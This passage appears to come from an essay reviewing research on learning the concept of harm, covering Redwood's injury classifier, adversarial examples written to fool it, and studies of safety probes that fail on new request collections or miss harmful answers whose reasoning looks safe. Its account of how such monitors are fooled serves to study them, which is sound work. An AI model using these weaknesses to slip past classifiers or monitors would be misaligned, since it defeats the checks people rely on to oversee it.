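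Contractors labelled passages of fan fiction as injurious, not injurious or unsure, and Redwood's researchers counted "unsure" as injurious as a precaution. They trained the first version of their classifier on 166,210 passages, about a tenth of them injurious. It was a pretrained model, so its earlier training text had already included words like "wound". Redwood also had a written definition of injury, but trained the classifier on passages and labels.

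The researchers tested the filter on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and it missed two. It missed so few because it rejected any passage to which it gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of injury. It therefore also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, or roughly ten for every injury it caught. This matters little in a story-writing system, because the first model can propose another sentence. Readers liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

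Two misses in 2,447 is impressive for a filter but weak evidence that the classifier had learned "injury". A classifier that detected fights, hospitals and cries of pain might also catch nearly every injury if its threshold were cautious enough, and it too would reject many harmless scenes.

The researchers also paid people to write passages in which someone is injured but which the classifier would accept, and trained it on these. People then needed about twice as long to find another such passage, but they still succeeded. The passages that the retrained classifier accepted more often implied an injury than described it. The retrained classifier did no better than before on ordinary passages.

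Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* was more critical of the project. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they fell well short. One of them had since written a passage describing an explicit and gruesome death, and the classifier accepted it. They also suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of passages that people had written to fool it. If so, it had partly learned to detect how a passage was produced rather than whether it described an injury.

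### Probes that fail on new requests

Researchers now often train a much smaller classifier, called a *probe*, on the numbers inside a language model. The model processes a request, and the probe receives the numbers the model has computed by the end of the request. Only the probe learns from the labels, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the model already represents harm somewhere in those numbers, the probe should only have to learn where.

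In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on one public collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. On other requests from the same two collections, the probes' accuracy was consistently above 98 per cent.

They then tested probes on collections not used in training. The safe training examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 30.5 per cent on the harmful requests in HarmBench, and from 0.4 to 43.4 per cent on those in AdvBench. Random guessing would have given about 50 per cent. Larger models did no better. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful examples, the probe on the Llama model with 8 billion weights detected 15.2 per cent of the AdvBench requests, and the probe on the 70-billion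 version detected 0.4 per cent.

A probe could get such scores if it had learned to detect harm but set *D*, the required degree of similarity, too high. It should then still flag a larger share of harmful requests than of ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on ordinary requests from a new collection, Dolly. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of these than of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so these probes seem to have learned the wrong *R*.

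To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with a program that only counts words and short sequences of words. This program was 84 to 100 per cent accurate, and usually above 95, when tested on requests from the same collections it was trained on. So a high score on such a test does not show that a probe responds to anything beyond vocabulary.

Next, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones, keeping the grammar the same. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original collections classified between 63 and 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. The probes classified at most 17 per cent of the reworded requests as harmful, and in one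 case none.

Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 per cent of a set of safe requests such as "How to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Taking the numbers from an earlier layer of the model did not solve the probes' problem with new collections, and other types of probe made much the same mistakes with the rewritten requests.

The researchers also asked three of the models directly to classify requests, without labelled examples. The models correctly classified between 96.5 and 99.8 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8 per cent of the ordinary ones.

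### Two ways of having the term

The probes and the direct questions concern the same networks. A model learns how people use "harmful" from a great deal of text, and its developers usually train it further to refuse dangerous requests. A question that contains a word like "harmful" or "safe" lets the model use what it has learned. The probe gets only a label of one or zero, which could stand for anything that separates the two sets of examples. A network can therefore have a usable general term that labelled examples fail to pick out, even when the learner has access to the network's internal numbers.

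The results from the direct questions are less conclusive than the high scores make them look. AdvBench has been public since 2023 and HarmBench since 2024, so some of these requests, or close copies of them, may have been in the models' training data. The ordinary and harmful collections also differ in phrasing, so a model that relied on phrasing could have scored well too. The comparison left out the rewritten requests, such as the one about bread. A modern model is unlikely to label baking as dangerous, but including those requests would have made the comparison fairer.

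A defender of labels could also say that the probes were trained on bad examples. All the harmful requests came from ForbiddenQuestions and all the safe ones from Alpaca, so "comes from ForbiddenQuestions" fitted the labels as well as "harmful" did. The probes may, for example, have learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as safe. This rule would fit much of the training data, because Alpaca consists of instructions, but it would classify a harmful request as safe if it were phrased as an instruction.

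This explanation is probably right about what went wrong, since rewording the harmless requests was enough to change the probes' answers. Phrasing was a shortcut, like the snow behind the wolves, and better examples could have ruled it out. A teacher could train the probe on many pairs like the bomb request, labelled "harmful", and the bread request, labelled "safe". Wang and colleagues used their rewrites only to test probes, so their results do not show that labels can never teach "harm".

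But the teacher can make up these pairs only if he already knows that the label doesn't refer to phrasing. The pairs would also leave "mentions a bomb" as a possible meaning. To exclude that, he would need safe requests with alarming words, like the one about the Python process, and harmful requests with innocent words. Each new set of examples rules out a rival meaning that somebody has already thought of. The probe contributes very little, because nothing in it favours harm over question marks as the feature to detect.

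### What counts as a new case

Other researchers have reported better transfer to new collections, though they differ in what they count as a new case. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harm into 55 categories, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hatred. They trained a separate probe for each category on only ten harmful prompts from it and ten safe ones from Alpaca. The probes' accuracy on held-out data averaged 90 per cent.

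To test the 55 probes on new material, the researchers combined them into a single classifier that gave each prompt its highest score from any probe. The classifier averaged 65 per cent accuracy on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 safe prompts, where labelling every prompt safe would have scored 50 per cent. It detected HarmBench prompts well in the middle layers of the Llama model, but on a Qwen model it misclassified far more of them as safe.

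The safe prompts in this test were school mathematics problems. These look nothing like requests for help with a crime, so a classifier could separate the two by vocabulary. This makes the test much easier than one that uses harmless rewrites as its safe prompts, and 65 per cent is a modest score on it.

Shah and colleagues also found that the 55 probes pointed in almost the same direction. In all but one layer of the Llama model, a single direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation among them. This may not count against McDowell's view that the things an evaluative term covers may have nothing else in common, because Alpaca supplied the safe examples for every category, and the shared direction could simply mean "unlike Alpaca". The probes also seem to have picked up more than harm, since the one for weapons responded strongly to "terrorism" but even more strongly to "the"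 and "Halifax".

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) instead used probes to try to predict, from the numbers inside a model, whether its final answer would be harmful. They studied seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To train the probes, they put labelled texts into a template with a question about whether a named concept was present, and a probe learned to predict the label from the model's internal numbers.

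The measure of success was the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Probes trained on the WildGuardMix collection scored between 81.7 and 96.0 per cent on its test set, and between 30.7 and 87.5 per cent on another collection, Aegis. Five of the seven models stayed above 70 per cent on Aegis, but the two Gemma models fell below chance.

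A second classifier, which tracked how a probe's score changed as the model reasoned, helped most where the probe was weak. It scored between 78.6 and 86.3 per cent on Aegis without any training on that collection. This is the best evidence so far that something learned from labelled harm can carry over to a new collection.

The result also gives some support to the claim that Wang and colleagues' probes had bad examples. WildGuardMix supplies both the harmful and the safe cases, so a learner can't get the labels right just by recognising which collection a text came from. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes combined information from the whole text. When they used only the last position, as Wang and colleagues' probes did, they scored about 20 points lower on average. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' measure is also easier to score well on, because it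 doesn't depend on the threshold a probe uses to separate harmful from safe.

Some researchers still do not test whether what a probe learns transfers to other data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on three collections of labelled examples and conclude that language models already contain information about safety. But they tested each probe only on the collection it had learned from, so a probe that had learned the quirks of that collection could have done as well as one that had learned to recognise harm.

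| Study | New harmful cases | New safe cases | Result on the same collection | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HarmBench and AdvBench | Ordinary requests from Dolly | At least 98.8% correct | 0–43.4% of harmful and 79.2–95.2% of safe cases correct |
| Shah and colleagues | HarmBench | Mathematics problems | 90% correct on average | 65% correct on average |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues, probes alone | Aegis | Aegis | 81.7–96.0% of pairs in the right order | 30.7–87.5% of pairs in the right order |
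| Khatri and colleagues | None | None | F1 of 82.7–99.1% | No test |

The scores in the table use different measures, so they shouldn't be used to rank the methods. None of the new cases resembles the poisoning with the butler in reserve. Most are requests that any competent speaker would recognise as harmful or harmless, and a probe could classify all of them correctly even if nothing in it distinguished the counterfactual account of harm from its rivals.

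### Labels with and without words

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on the same texts with and without their template, which names the concept, so their results can be used to check whether naming it helps a learner. Without the template, nothing in the input specified what to look for. They combined information from different positions in the text in two ways. When they took the strongest signal, the probes averaged 92.1 per cent across the seven models with the template and 94.0 without it. When they took the average signal, the figures were 93.1 with the template and 92.4 without it.

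Naming the concept therefore made little difference on average. This is surprising, because some models did better on the feathered camels when the prompt named the categories. But the small difference was measured on WildGuardMix's own test set, where labels alone already work well. A name might help more on a new collection, where the learner has to choose between rules that fit the original labels equally well.

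A name is also much less informative than a definition or a reason, such as the teacher's remark about the cook. Wang and colleagues' direct questions did far better than their labels, but the questions changed two things at once. They used words, and they let the whole model answer instead of a small probe.

A fair comparison would give one model the same labelled cases three times: with the labels alone, with a written definition, and with a sentence explaining each label. Some test cases would need to have different answers under different plausible definitions. If a written definition improved the model's answers on those cases, it would probably do so by specifying what to compare, not just by repeating the word.

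### Borrowing people's sense of similarity

Researchers can give a learner a sense of similarity closer to people's instead of telling it which respect matters. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty. People also rated how similar the actions in each pair were, and the researchers obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from about 20 language models.

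A simple learning program then received one language model's similarity scores and tried to learn people's ratings. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, it chose one of 25 actions and found out roughly how people had rated that action. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

The program predicts the rating of a new action from its similarity to actions it has tried. In one version, the prediction is

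*ŷ* = *k*ᵀ**K**⁻¹*y*,

where *y* lists the ratings it has learned, *k* lists how similar the new action is to each action it has tried, and **K** records how similar those actions are to one another. Suppose it has learned that "steal sweets" scores −1 and "return a lost wallet" scores +1, and that the two have a similarity of 0. The new action is "keep a lost wallet". If its similarity to stealing is 0.8 and to returning a wallet 0.1, the prediction is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7. If the similarity scores instead reflect shared words, and are 0.3 and 0.9, the prediction is +0.6. The labels are the same both times, but the second learner approves of keeping the wallet.

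Programs did better when their similarity scores were more like people's. For morality, the correlation between this resemblance and the average rating of the new actions a program chose was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers considered only similarities between the tried and untried actions, which matter most for the prediction. The correlation was positive for nine of the ten scales. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because it depends on who is doing the action.

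Correlations across language models could be due to other differences between the models. But when the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarity scores towards people's, performance improved for every model, which is better evidence that the scores themselves matter. As a check, they also rewarded the program for choosing long descriptions, and human-like scores were not the best guide to choosing those.

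The evidence is less clear on whether such a learner is safer while it is still learning. Programs that were more human-like by the overall measure of similarity chose slightly more bad actions during training on the scales for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22, but fewer on the other six.

The program's better choices among new actions give some support to McDowell's idea that a learner needs something like human concerns. But people who compare two actions may already be thinking about whether both are wrong. If they are, the similarity scores contain some of the moral judgments the program is supposed to learn, and its *R* comes from people who already have the evaluative terms. The study also covered only 50 actions, and its raters were from the United States, so it provides little evidence about values on which societies differ.

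### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A system can recognise harm without avoiding it. In Wang and colleagues' direct test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights recognised at least 99.5 per cent of the harmful requests. When Shah and colleagues gave the same model 100 harmful requests from another collection, 11 of its replies were unsafe. An automated attack designed to get past its safeguards succeeded 94 per cent of the time. The studies used different requests, but the gap is so large that a failure to recognise harm probably doesn't explain all of it.

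Shah and colleagues also used their probes to change the model's behaviour. They took the direction that the 55 probes shared and pushed the model's internal numbers away from it while the model wrote its replies. With a strong enough push, all 100 replies to the harmful requests were judged safe, though the model scored lower on a general knowledge test. The method had less effect on the automated attack, which still succeeded half the time. Another model trained to detect harm judged whether the replies were safe, so any mistakes it has learned would affect these figures too.

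They also removed the direction altogether. If the model had relied on it to recognise requests it should refuse, its replies should have become less safe, but the number of safe replies rose from 89 to 91. New probes could still identify harmful prompts from the numbers that remained, so the model may have been using something else. A probe can evidently be accurate without finding what the model acts on.

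Even a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to whether its final answer will be harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that in 3 to 12 per cent of cases, either the reasoning or the answer was harmful but not both. In these cases, their methods detected only about 40 per cent of the harmful answers at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on safe ones.

Redwood Research's classifier only had to recognise injuries, and the developers had set the system to discard whatever the classifier rejected. Redwood later pointed out that such a classifier can fail just because it does not understand a passage, even if it is "trying its best". A bigger model might make fewer of these mistakes, but this would be little evidence of whether a system that understands harm will refrain from causing it. The team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story-writing model itself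 to avoid them. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and one that did fail would probably have understood enough to avoid it.
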